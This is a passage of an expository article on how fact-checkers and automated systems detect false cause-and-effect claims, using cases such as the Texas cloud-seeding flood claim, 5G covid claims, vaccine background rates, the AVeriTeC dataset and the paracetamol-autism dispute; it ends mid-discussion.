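# Detecting false cause-and-effect claims in fact-checking

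## What a causal claim says and the ways it can be wrong

Fact-checking means assessing whether public statements are true. Publishers check statements before printing them, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States check speeches, news reports and social media posts after they appear. For a little over a decade, computer scientists have been trying to automate parts of this work. Many of the statements are causal claims, meaning claims that one event or condition caused, prevented or contributed to another. A causal claim can be false even when everything it mentions happened.

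On 4 July 2025, flash floods in central Texas killed more than 100 people. Two days earlier, Rainmaker Technology Corp. had seeded two clouds over the eastern part of south-central Texas, releasing particles into them to draw out more rain. Social media users concluded that the seeding had caused the flood. Czopek (2025), in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation’s cloud seeding*, rated the claim false for PolitiFact. Both events happened, so a checker who checked only whether each event occurred would have passed the claim. In *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods*, EBU Spotlight judged the map and company activity report in circulation to be genuine but, in all likelihood, falsely connected to the flood.

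Czopek's evidence against the connection varies in strength. The company's chief executive said that the seeded clouds broke up on the afternoon of 2 July, more than 24 hours before the storm developed, but that is the company's own account, and the federal agency that collects such reports did not answer PolitiFact's questions. The physical argument does not depend on the company. Travis Herzog, a Houston meteorologist, pointed out that seeding cannot create a cloud and can raise the rainfall from an existing one by 20 percent at most. Science Feedback, a second fact-checker, reported that seeding had almost no influence on how hard the rain fell.

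A claim is a public statement that someone sets out to check, and evidence is the text or data they check it against. The verdict is that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is not enough to decide. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because automated systems often use evidence without verifying it. An event is something that happens, but in fact-checking the word also has to cover lasting conditions and failures to act. Philosophers disagree about whether a failure to water a plant is an event, but fact-checkers still have to check ordinary political claims such as "the ministry's inaction caused the shortage". A causal claim contains a missing-link error if both events are real but unconnected.

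One defence is to judge the causal link separately. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, a Facebook post claimed that Wuhan was the first place with 5G, the mobile phone technology, and that 5G had wrecked people's immune systems there. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, checked each part of the post. It found that Wuhan was one of the first cities with 5G trials, though perhaps not the first, and that there was no evidence that 5G had harmed anyone's immune system.

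### Single events and general rules

A causal claim can be about a single case, such as "The drought caused the famine," or about a general pattern, such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) calls the first token causation and the second type causation. Lawyers make the same distinction using different terms. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) separates specific causation (did this agent cause this person's disease?) from general causation (is the agent capable of causing the disease?). The World Health Organization's manual for investigating illness after vaccination, *Causality assessment of an Adverse Event Following Immunization (AEFI)* (2019), words the two questions more plainly as "Did it?" and "Can it?"

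Whether something can cause an effect and whether it did so in a particular case are separate questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, that shot caused a hole-in-one, even though hitting trees does not generally cause them. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. The general answer mostly helps a checker rule claims out. Under the WHO manual, a strong "no" to "Can it?" counts against causation in any single case, while a "yes" is merely consistent with it. Herzog's point about the limits of cloud seeding is a "Can it?" argument, so it holds even if the company's dates are wrong.

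According to the manual, a single report that someone fell ill after a vaccination usually cannot establish or exclude a causal link. The exceptions need something like a laboratory finding. For example, doctors can show that a mumps vaccine caused a patient's meningitis by isolating the vaccine virus from the spinal fluid. The verdict on a claim like "the vaccine killed my neighbour" will therefore often be that there is not enough evidence. Such reports can still point to a real risk. After the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield came into use in the United States in 1998, some vaccinated infants developed a bowel obstruction, and at first nobody knew whether the vaccine was responsible. Investigators then found a higher risk among vaccinated infants, and in October 1999 the US advisory committee on immunisation stopped recommending the vaccine.

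### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual way to distinguish "caused" from "came before" is the counterfactual test of whether the effect would have happened without the cause. David Hume wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", and David Lewis built a theory on the idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives Lewis's definition. If *c* and *e* are two distinct events that both occurred, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. The rain in central Texas did not causally depend on the flight of 2 July 2025, because the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry would still have brought the rain without it.

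Lewis's counterfactual test holds the past fixed up to the moment of the supposed cause. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, and someone might reason that without the ice cream sales the day could not have been hot, and that fewer people would have drowned on a cooler day. Lewis rules out the first step, which he calls backtracking. In his test the day stays hot and people still go swimming, so the drownings do not depend on the ice cream sales.

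The counterfactual test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, doesn't shoot. If the first had not fired, the second would have, so the death does not depend on the shot that caused it. Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, and the bullet depends on the first assassin, but no such chain connects the second assassin to the death. In a more ordinary case, a patient with a terminal disease dies of a mistaken morphine overdose. The morphine caused her death, although the disease would have killed her later. So "it would have happened anyway" is good evidence against a causal claim but does not always refute it, and a checker also has to ask what steps led to the effect.

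Many causes only change the probability of an effect. For these, Lewis asked whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause, which is closer to what most claims about health or policy can mean.

### The errors and what exposes them

A missing link is one of at least seven ways a causal claim can be wrong. The example below of a wrong sign, where the supposed cause actually prevents the effect, comes from *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025). The paper's system labels the relation between two events as cause, prevent, enable or intend.

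| Error | Example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | Leicester has 5G, and 5G put it back into lockdown | Places with 5G and no new lockdown; outbreaks in places without 5G; physical limits on what radio waves can do |
| Common cause | Ice cream causes drownings, since both rise together | A third factor, hot weather, that drives both; no association among equally hot days |
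| Reversed direction | Lice keep people healthy, since the sick have none | Signs that the supposed effect acts on the supposed cause: fever drives lice away |
| Wrong sign | Daily exercise causes muscle fatigue | Studies in which people who exercise daily have less fatigue than comparable people who do not |
| Effect before cause | A vaccine caused a rash that a doctor had noted a week before the injection | Dated records of both events |
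| One cause presented as the only one | Heavy rain alone caused the Texas flood | Other conditions that contributed, such as steep hills and soil that soaks up little water |
| A cause or effect that never happened | Seeding directly over the flooded area on 3 July caused the Texas flood | Flight logs and activity reports |

Checking each event on its own reliably catches only the last of these errors. It also catches an effect that came before its supposed cause if the checker records the dates, but it misses the other five.

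The evidence against the Leicester claim came from comparisons with other places. Full Fact's *Leicester going back into lockdown has nothing to do with 5G* noted that the city had had 5G since at least November 2019, and that Hull, Leeds and Newcastle, which got it soon afterwards, were not going back into lockdown. The British government's guidance, *5G and coronavirus (COVID-19)*, added that the virus was spreading in many countries without 5G. Neither comparison is conclusive alone. A real cause may have its effect only in combination with another factor, which Hull may lack, and an illness may have several causes, of which 5G could in principle be one. The guidance's other point, that viruses cannot travel on radio waves or mobile networks, rules out these possibilities.

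The only criterion the WHO manual treats as essential for a causal link is that the exposure comes before the effect. But people can notice events in the wrong order. Medieval Europeans saw lice leave a person before that person seemed ill. The fever had come first, but without thermometers hardly anyone noticed it until other symptoms appeared.

A wrong sign can be harder to identify than it looks, because whether the evidence shows the opposite of the claim depends on the wording of both. In an example from Rebboud and colleagues, the claim is that exercising daily causes muscle fatigue over time, and the evidence is that daily *low-intensity* exercise prevents *chronic* muscle fatigue. The two contradict each other only if a reader treats both kinds of exercise and both kinds of fatigue as the same, so someone who trains hard every day could accept both.

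Presenting one cause as the only one is a milder fault, and the verdict depends on what "caused" means in the sentence. The remnants of the tropical storm caused the Texas flood in the sense that it would not have happened without them. But the terrain also contributed by funneling water quickly into creeks and rivers, and a claim that left it out would mislead anyone deciding where to build. Such ambiguities are partly why people dispute whether causal claims can be checked at all.

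### The arithmetic of coincidence

Missing-link errors thrive where the supposed cause is very common. Suppose that a million people receive a harmless vaccine, and that in a group like theirs 1 percent die in an ordinary year. The number who will die within a week of the injection is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 7/365 ≈ 192.

Those deaths are real and each follows a vaccination, but we would expect about 192 of them even if the vaccine were harmless. A list of the names and dates would therefore look damning without being evidence of harm. The useful evidence is the difference between the observed and expected numbers of deaths. Chance alone moves the count by roughly the square root of the expected number (about 14 here), so a total between 165 and 219 would be unremarkable, while 400 would need explaining.

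Vaccine researchers do this calculation routinely. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) multiplied the number of people vaccinated by the background rate of a condition and the length of the time window. For a million migrant workers in Guangdong, where sudden adult death syndrome kills 110 people per 100,000 each year, they expected 3 sudden deaths within a day of vaccination, 21 within a week and about 127 within six weeks, even if the vaccine caused none. They also report that in 2006 Israel, without such a figure ready, interrupted its influenza vaccination campaign because four people died within 24 hours of their injections. All four turned out to have been at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses, and the campaign resumed.

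Comparing observed with expected cases can also support a causal claim. By March 2021 about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received AstraZeneca's covid-19 vaccine, and European Pharmaceutical Review's *EMA clears use of COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* reported 469 cases of blood clots after vaccination, fewer than expected in the general population. But the reports included 18 cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain. Belgium's medicines regulator, FAMHP, told doctors that reports of clots combined with low blood platelets exceeded the expected number, so a causal link could not be ruled out. In April, after comparing observed with expected cases, the European Medicines Agency judged a causal relationship plausible for these very rare clots (EMA, 2021).

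The same episode shows that one thing can both cause and prevent an outcome. The BMJ reported that Sabine Straus, who chaired the agency's safety committee, said covid-19 itself causes blood clots, so a vaccine that prevents the disease probably lowers the overall risk of clots. Philosophers discuss a similar case, birth control pills, which can promote thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. The claim "The vaccine causes clots" may be right about one pathway but wrong about the overall effect, so a checker needs to know which the speaker meant.

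The comparison depends on the expected number, which is harder to get right than the multiplication suggests because people close to death tend not to get vaccinated. *Pfizer COVID19 vaccine is not associated with acute cardiovascular events excluding myocarditis*, a national study, found that people died at only 0.25 to 0.35 times the average population rate in the first 50 days after their second dose. At a ratio of 0.3, the expected number in the example above falls from 192 deaths to about 58. A count of 100 would then look low against the population average even though it is well above the number expected for the people vaccinated.

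Comparing case counts with historical rates can also suggest a causal link where none exists. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this method on outcomes that vaccines do not cause and on artificial outcomes with a known added risk. The method missed at most 20 percent of the added risks, but it raised false alarms for 20 to 100 percent of the outcomes that vaccines do not cause, depending on the analysis. An excess over the expected number is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that a vaccine caused the excess.

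### How automated systems check a claim, and how to score them

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into stages. A system first finds a claim worth checking, such as "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" rather than "water is wet". It then retrieves evidence, usually from a source its designers trust, such as Wikipedia or search engine results. Finally, it gives a verdict and produces a justification that explains the verdict to a reader. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same sequence, with the explanation as an added last step and "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence" as the possible verdicts. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that extends the last step by writing whole fact-checking articles of the kind a professional might publish.

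Researchers have studied some stages more than others. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools, cites a content analysis in which only 31 percent of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence. This gap is serious for causal claims because even a simple search can leave out the evidence that matters. A search for the Texas claim will readily turn up pages confirming that the seeding and the flood happened, but a system that stops there has no evidence about whether the seeding caused the flood.

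Some research on fake-news detection also uses causal vocabulary, but for a different task from checking whether one event caused another. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses causal statistics to stop a detector from relying on misleading cues such as emotional words or image filters.

Researchers score verdicts with several measures, and an example shows why one is not enough. In a set of 100 causal claims, 70 are true and 30 are false. A system labels 80 of them "supported", including 63 true claims and 17 false ones, and labels the other 20 "refuted". The system is compared with a constant-answer baseline, a program that labels every claim "supported" without reading it.

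| Measure | What it counts | The system | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of its "supported" verdicts that are right | 63 of 80, or 79% | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Recall | Share of the true claims that it marks "supported" | 63 of 70, or 90% | 70 of 70, or 100% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 84% | 82% |
| Specificity | Share of the false claims that it rejects | 13 of 30, or 43% | 0 of 30, or 0% |

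F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum, and it stays low if either of them is low. The system's F1 is 84 percent, but a program with no ability gets 82. Specificity separates the two and shows the system's main weakness, which is that it lets more than half of the false causal claims through. The choice of which verdict to count matters as much. Scored on "refuted" instead of "supported", the same answers give a precision of 65 percent (13 of the system's 20 refutations are right), a recall of 43 percent and an F1 of 52 percent.

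## How common causal claims are in fact-checks, and whether they can be checked

Rebboud and colleagues begin their paper by calling mistaken cause-and-effect links "a common reason to reject a claim" in fact-checking. They cite no source for this, and it is hard to confirm. Researchers have counted how many checked claims are causal, and their data give a rough idea of how often fact-checkers refute such claims, but hardly anyone has recorded how often the causal part was the reason for the refutation.

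### How many checked claims are causal

The most useful count comes from AVeriTeC, a dataset for training and testing automated fact-checking systems. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes 4,568 claims checked by 50 organisations, including PolitiFact, Full Fact and Africa Check. Because journalists tend to pick claims that look false, the researchers included every claim from 2020 and 2021 that a fact-checker had marked true and only a random selection of the others. Even so, 57 percent of the claims in the training portion are labelled "refuted". The dataset shows what kinds of claims fact-checkers take on, though it over-represents true ones, and it can't be used to estimate how often public claims are false.

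For each claim, one annotator read the fact-checking article, rewrote the claim so that it made sense on its own and marked its type. A second annotator broke the fact-checker's work into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool designed to exclude anything published after the claim. A third, who saw only the claim and these questions and answers, gave a verdict and explained it. If this verdict differed from the second annotator's, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts still differed, the researchers discarded the claim. When new annotators redid 100 of the finished claims, their agreement with the original verdicts was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

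Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, a claim is causal if checking it mainly involves assessing whether one thing caused another, such as whether the price of crude oil rose because of the Suez blockage. Annotators could choose more than one type for a claim, and were told to do so for claims such as "The prime minister never flies, because he has a fear of airplanes", which is about both a habit and its cause. Annotators labelled 11.5 percent of the 3,068 training claims causal, 10.8 percent of the 500 development claims and 11.9 percent of the 1,000 test claims, or about 526 claims in total (one in nine).

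The true share of causal claims in fact-checkers' work is probably somewhat higher. The researchers removed predictions, such as a claim that a tax cut will create jobs. They also removed claims on which annotators could not agree, and annotators seem likely to disagree more often about causes than about facts such as where someone went to university.

Other ways of counting give very different answers. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) describes a labelling scheme that researchers developed with Full Fact for sentences from political television. Of 4,080 sentences, 2.6 percent were labelled "correlation or causation", with "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" as an example. But the 4,080 sentences include some that make no claim at all, and each could have only one label, so a sentence with both a statistic and a cause might not count as causal. These figures therefore don't show that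 fact-checkers seek out causal claims four times as often as politicians make them.

Rebboud and colleagues found a far larger share in AVeriTeC itself. Their filter detected an event relation in 69 percent of the 2,783 claims that had usable written evidence (all but 850). This figure is higher than 11.5 percent mostly because the filter uses a broader definition, accepting any wording in which one event causes, prevents, enables or is meant to bring about another. One of the paper's examples of an intended effect is a company that "implemented a marketing strategy to boost the product sales". A fact-checker given that sentence would probably check only whether the strategy existed. Causal wording is therefore very common in checked claims, but the truth of only about a tenth of them depends mainly on a causal link.

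### What a verdict on a causal claim covers

AVeriTeC's guidelines directly address the missing-link error. Annotators normally split a compound claim into parts and judge each part separately. Splitting the guidelines' invented example, "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies", would remove the causal link. The verdict on a claim of this form must apply to that link, not to either of the statements it connects.

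Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as false when they find no evidence for it, even if they have none against it. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, annotators should instead choose "not enough evidence", unless what they did find makes the claim very unlikely. This matters for causal claims because a fact-checker often has only a lack of evidence to report, as Full Fact did with the Wuhan 5G post.

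Sometimes a checker needs to know why people believe a claim. "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks" sounds like a claim that the vaccines poison sharks, and a search for vaccinated sharks would find no evidence for or against it. The argument behind it was that manufacturing the vaccines required a chemical extracted from sharks, which a checker can look up. AVeriTeC records who made each claim, which helps because a system can then search for that person's reasoning.

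### How an early system scored on causal claims

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a baseline system to show how hard the dataset is. It searches Google, selects three passages, writes a question for each passage to answer, and decides whether each answer supports or refutes the claim. A correct verdict earns credit only if the system's questions and answers are worded similarly enough to the annotators'. The researchers report results by claim type at two standards of resemblance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

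| Claim type | Score at the looser standard (0.2) | Score at the stricter standard (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Event or property | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Causal | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Position of a public figure | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Causal claims scored near the bottom, but the gaps are weaker evidence than they look. If the scores come from the 1,000 test claims, 0.11 means about 13 correct answers out of 119 causal claims, and 0.04 means about 5. With so few claims, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between causal and numerical claims more than 10% of the time under the looser standard and about 3% of the time under the stricter one. Causal claims are not clearly harder than claims about events.

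The scoring is also harsh. When two groups of people researched the same 100 claims, the wording of their questions and answers had an average match score of only 0.22, so a typical human annotator would fail the stricter standard. Causal claims may be affected more than others because there is often more than one good way to refute them. For example, one person might answer the Leicester 5G claim by naming cities that had 5G but no new lockdown, while another might explain what radio waves can do. Their answers would share few words even though both would be right.

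Part of the problem was the search. The researchers examined 20 claims from the development set by hand. Searches based on the claim and the system's own questions found useful evidence for 9 of them, while searches using the human annotators' questions would have found it for 16. For a causal claim, the right question is usually about something the claim does not mention, such as a city without 5G.

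The baseline is from 2023 and uses models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the pattern has persisted. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which describes a competition on claims that combine text with images, reports that the weaker entries struggled with causal claims, as in earlier competitions, but cautions that the test set contained few of them.

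### Do fact-checkers reject causal claims more often?

If causal errors were an especially common reason for rejection, we would expect claims containing a causal relation to be rejected more often than the rest. AVeriTeC allows a rough comparison. Rebboud and colleagues dropped claims with the verdict "not enough evidence", which their rule-based system cannot return, and kept 1,759 training claims containing an event relation. The table compares these with the whole training portion, also excluding "not enough evidence" claims.

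| Verdict | All training claims | Claims with an event relation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 63% | 61% |
| Supported | 30% | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 7% | 6% |

Fact-checkers had refuted the claims with an event relation slightly less often than the claims the filter removed. By subtraction, they had refuted about 66 percent of the roughly 1,000 removed claims. The comparison is imperfect because the filter also removed claims whose only evidence was a yes-or-no answer, and those may differ in other ways. The filter also kept more than two-thirds of all claims, which would blur any difference specific to truly causal ones. A better test would compare the verdicts on the roughly 353 training claims that annotators labelled causal with the verdicts on the rest. The dataset contains the necessary labels, but neither paper reports the result.

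Even that comparison would not show why the claims failed. AVeriTeC records how fact-checkers worked, for instance whether they consulted experts or compared numbers, but not which error they found. Judging from the shares, if fact-checkers refute causal claims at the usual rate, claims that are mainly about a causal link account for about one refutation in nine. Whether that makes causal error "a common reason" depends partly on how one defines "common", though it is clearly not the usual reason. The estimate would be too low if many claims labelled as numerical or event claims also failed because of a false cause, which could easily happen when a politician cites real statistics to imply a false cause.

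The nearest thing to a count of fact-checked claims by what is wrong with them comes from research on fallacies, which are recognisable types of bad argument. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) describes a dataset by Musi and colleagues, who examined 1,135 news items and social media posts about covid-19 that five organisations had fact-checked. They found fallacies in 621 of them and sorted these into ten types, two of which are causal: "post hoc" (assuming that one event caused another because it came first) and "false cause".

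*Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) used 19 examples of false causality from a covid-19 collection, compared with 13 of cherry-picking, 10 of appeals to false authority and 8 of false analogy. But these examples are a small selection for testing language models, and a fallacy in a post is not necessarily why the fact-checker rejected it. *Missci* (2024) gets closer to the fact-checkers' own reasons, because its annotators reconstructed each fallacy from the fact-checking article. However, its scheme groups false causes with claims that wrongly name a single cause, so it can't distinguish claims with no causal link from claims that give only part of the explanation.

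### Causal claims that nobody selected for checking

Fact-checkers' records are all skewed because someone chose the claims for looking doubtful. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias by starting from tweets on medical subjects. It reduces their claims to two terms and a relation, such as "fear causes a weakened immune system". The resulting dataset, BEAR-FACT, contains 1,448 claims from 572 tweets.

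Two annotators then looked for an article on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that supported or refuted each claim. They first searched for the two terms together and read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. If that failed, they reworded the search, and after three minutes without success they marked the claim unverifiable. They found at least partial support for 62 percent of the claims and at least partial refutation for 7 percent. They could not verify the remaining 31 percent.

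Claims of the form "X causes Y" were most often supported, less often unverifiable, and least often refuted, which matches the overall pattern. Claims that X does *not* cause Y were mostly refuted or unverifiable, and the difference was statistically significant. One likely reason is that researchers publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. Another is that searching for two terms together tends to bring up papers that connect them. This is a problem for fact-checking, because correcting a false causal claim means claiming that X does not cause Y.

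Annotators refuted only a small minority of causal claims taken directly from social media, whereas in AVeriTeC, fact-checkers had refuted about six in ten of the claims with event relations that they chose to examine. Much of the impression that causal claims are usually wrong could come from how fact-checkers select claims.

However, a "supported" label in BEAR-FACT required less evidence than it would in a newspaper. The annotators, who had no formal medical training, could stop after finding one supporting article. An article showing that two conditions occur together might pass as support for the claim that one causes the other. In a smaller trial, nine students and ten people with a biomedical background each checked the same ten claims. Two participants sometimes cited the same article for opposite verdicts. The participants with a biomedical background agreed with each other no more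 than the students did.

For about a fifth of the 447 unverifiable claims, the annotators were confident that evidence existed but that they had failed to find it, as with the claim that being trapped in a fire causes post-traumatic stress disorder. For about a quarter, they were confident that no evidence existed, as with the claim that strontium in "chem trails" (aircraft vapour trails that some people believe are sprayed chemicals) causes cancer. They were unsure about the rest.

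Wührl and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a claim's wording alone whether anyone would find evidence, and wording was evidently a poor guide. The classifier's F1 on verifiable claims was 0.82, but labeling every claim verifiable would score about the same, since 69 percent of them were. On unverifiable claims its F1 was 0.27, and it identified only 18 percent of them.

### How PolitiFact handles claims with several parts

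A claim can also be impossible to verify in principle, and critics have long argued that fact-checkers ignore this. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, tested this criticism on a random sample of 858 checks that PolitiFact published between 2007 and 2019. PolitiFact met most of their 24 criteria, which came partly from the critics and partly from the industry's own code of principles. But in 279 checks (33 percent), it gave one rating to a statement that made several claims, and in 92 (11 percent), it rated something that Nieminen and Sankari considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague comparison.

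Neither figure measures causal claims. Nieminen and Sankari knew of the objection that such claims are hard to check, but they deliberately left it out. Applying it would have meant judging whether PolitiFact's ratings were correct, and their study was about how PolitiFact chose and handled its claims. The 11 percent figure is therefore not evidence that fact-checkers overreach when they check causal claims.

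Nieminen and Sankari's objection to single ratings applies to causal claims, since each asserts two events and a link. If a fact-checker rates "the ministry's inaction caused the shortage" half true, a reader cannot tell whether the ministry was partly to blame or the shortage was real and the ministry blameless. They recommend separate ratings. Another solution is AVeriTeC's rule of judging only the link, but the fact-checker then needs to tell readers that the rating doesn't cover the events.

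Their list of uncheckable claims creates a more serious problem. It includes predictions of what a policy will do, and Nieminen and Sankari extend it to checks of what *would have* happened if a failed proposal had become law, which they describe as claims about a future that never came about. But the counterfactual test relies on statements of this kind, so ruling out all claims about alternatives that never happened would rule out nearly all causal claims, including those with excellent evidence.

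### The dispute over rating causes as facts

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers treat facts as unambiguous and so leave no room for genuine political disagreement. They criticised practices such as rating several facts as one and rating predictions, and they also saw causal claims as a problem. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, more explicitly distinguished verifiable facts from claims about the causes of political, social and economic phenomena, which he called "contestable".

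Two claims help show where this argument works. There is strong evidence for the first, that the RotaShield vaccine caused bowel obstructions in some infants. The second is Donald Trump's "I've stopped six wars", which PolitiFact rated. AEI, a Washington think tank, objected in 2025 that nobody has a definitive counterfactual for it, meaning nobody knows whether the wars would have gone on without him.

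The counterfactual for RotaShield cannot be observed either, since no one can see how the same infants would have fared without the vaccine. But investigators had a good substitute in the many similar infants who had not received it. The six wars offer nothing comparable. There were only six, each had its own history, and there is no group of similar conflicts that differed only in that Trump stayed out. An unobservable counterfactual therefore does not by itself make a claim uncheckable, and the problem with the six wars is the lack of an adequate comparison.

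The subject of a causal claim is not a reliable guide to the strength of the evidence, although Uscinski could reply that RotaShield is a medical matter and his argument concerns politics, society and the economy. The claim that 5G put Leicester back into lockdown is about the cause of a government decision, and Full Fact refuted it with little difficulty. Some medical claims, such as that a vaccine killed a particular neighbour, may never be settled. His warning is sound for claims like the one about the six wars, but applying it to whole subjects would keep checkers from exposing falsehoods that they could refute.

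The "six wars" claim has other faults that Uscinski and Butler would recognise. It combines six causal claims into one, and both "stopped" and "wars" are vague. A checker could establish whether the fighting ended in each case and whether American officials took part in the talks. Finding that a conflict was still going on could refute the claim for that conflict. But if the fighting did end after American mediation, these facts would not show whether the mediation ended it.

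Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, defended fact-checking on other grounds. She argued that Uscinski and Butler took examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, generalised too far and gave no numbers for some of their criticisms. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent conclusions. Uscinski replied that agreement does not establish accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases.

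Amazeen's argument is strong for RotaShield, where any agreement between fact-checkers would come from reading the same studies, which a reader could check. It is much weaker for the six wars, where two fact-checkers might agree only because they consulted the same experts or made the same guess about what would have happened. Nieminen and Sankari cite a 2018 study by Lim, which found that fact-checkers agree well on obvious truths and falsehoods but less well on ambiguous statements. Consistency is thus lowest for the claims that most worried the critics. Uscinski also complained that Amazeen had ignored his distinction between verifiable facts and contestable causes. A finding about fact-checks in general cannot show whether ratings of causal claims are reliable.

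More recent writers accept part of the criticism and try to improve fact-checking. Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checking in journalism*, name causal relations as one of three deep-rooted challenges to fact-checking, along with degrees of objectivism and "truth regimes". They propose three remedies, "rigour", "presentation" and "audience engagement", and insist that fact-checkers be open about the subjective elements in their work. *And That's a Fact* (2024) similarly criticises the ideal of the fact-checker as a neutral reporter of objective facts and suggests using theories of argument to understand the role.

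Rigour matters most in the RotaShield case, where the fact-checker reports the higher risk among vaccinated infants and explains why chance is an unlikely explanation. In the case of the six wars, greater rigour would not produce the missing comparison. Presentation matters more there, because the fact-checker can list what happened in each conflict and say openly that the final step is a judgement. This is close to what AEI wanted when it urged fact-checkers to be candid about what they cannot know, but AEI would have them leave such claims unrated. The remedies do not establish when the evidence is good enough to justify a rating, which is where the two sides disagree.

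A verdict for uncertain claims would remove some of the pressure. Nieminen and Sankari suggest that fact-checkers consider a separate category for uncheckable claims, so that they can discuss a claim without rating it on a scale from true to false. AVeriTeC already has two suitable verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and the six wars claim could reasonably receive either.

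Automated systems have been especially bad at these verdicts. Given the annotators' evidence, the AVeriTeC baseline reached an F1 of 0.74 on refuted claims, but 0.59 on claims with not enough evidence and 0.15 on those with conflicting evidence. When it had to find its own evidence, the last two scores fell to 0.16 and 0.10. In the 2026 image-text competition, every system scored close to zero on both of these verdicts.

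## Two causal claims that fact-checkers rejected

Two fact-checks from 2025 show how a refuted causal claim differs from an unproven one. Fact-checkers concluded that cloud seeding did not cause the Texas floods. PolitiFact concluded only that no study had shown that taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism.

### What the US administration claimed about paracetamol

At a White House press conference on 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen and often buy as Tylenol. According to *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* (Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues, 2026), he called it a "big factor" in autism.

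Other officials made weaker or stronger versions of the claim. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors the same day that "a causal relationship has not been established", in a notice reprinted in Healthcare Journal of Arkansas' *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy* (2025). But the agency's head, Marty Makary, told Fox News that the evidence of a causal relationship was overwhelming, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The White House fact sheet mentioned only a "possible link", according to Fact Crescendo's *Did Donald Trump Claim Tylenol Causes Autism*. A checker could reject Makary's claim without showing that the drug is harmless, but hardly any evidence could refute a claim as weak as "possible link".

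PolitiFact had examined the causal claim a week earlier, when newspapers reported that an announcement was coming. Czopek (2025), in *Research doesn’t show using Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism*, explained that some studies had found an association and others had not, and that an association does not establish a cause. She gave the claim no rating. After the press conference, PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to Trump's separate claim that there is "no downside" to avoiding the drug. That claim was much easier to refute because untreated fever in pregnancy carries known risks.

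### Where the association comes from

*Prenatal and postnatal exposure to acetaminophen in relation to autism spectrum* (Alemany, Avella-García and colleagues, 2021) did find the association in pooled data from six groups of European children. The administration relied on Prada and colleagues' 2025 review of 46 studies, which found "strong evidence of a likely association" with autism and with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

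Tunnicliffe and colleagues found serious faults in that review. It counted how many studies had found a statistically significant association, which ignores the size of each effect. It also averaged the scores for different kinds of bias, so four autism studies were rated as having a low risk of bias despite a critical flaw in at least one respect. The review's senior author had been an expert witness in litigation over the drug. He declared this, but the review did not explain how the team had managed the conflict of interest.

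Better reviewing would not have removed the association, though, so a checker still has to explain it. A common cause in the family may explain it. Brian Lee, an epidemiologist at Drexel University, told PolitiFact that women with a genetic predisposition to autism or ADHD tend to have more pain and migraine in pregnancy and take more painkillers. They can also pass the predisposition to their children. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a 2026 review, cites a measurement of part of this pathway, in which a mother's odds of taking paracetamol late in pregnancy were 11 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in her genetic risk score for ADHD. That tendency is weak, but the association it has to explain is also weak in the largest study.

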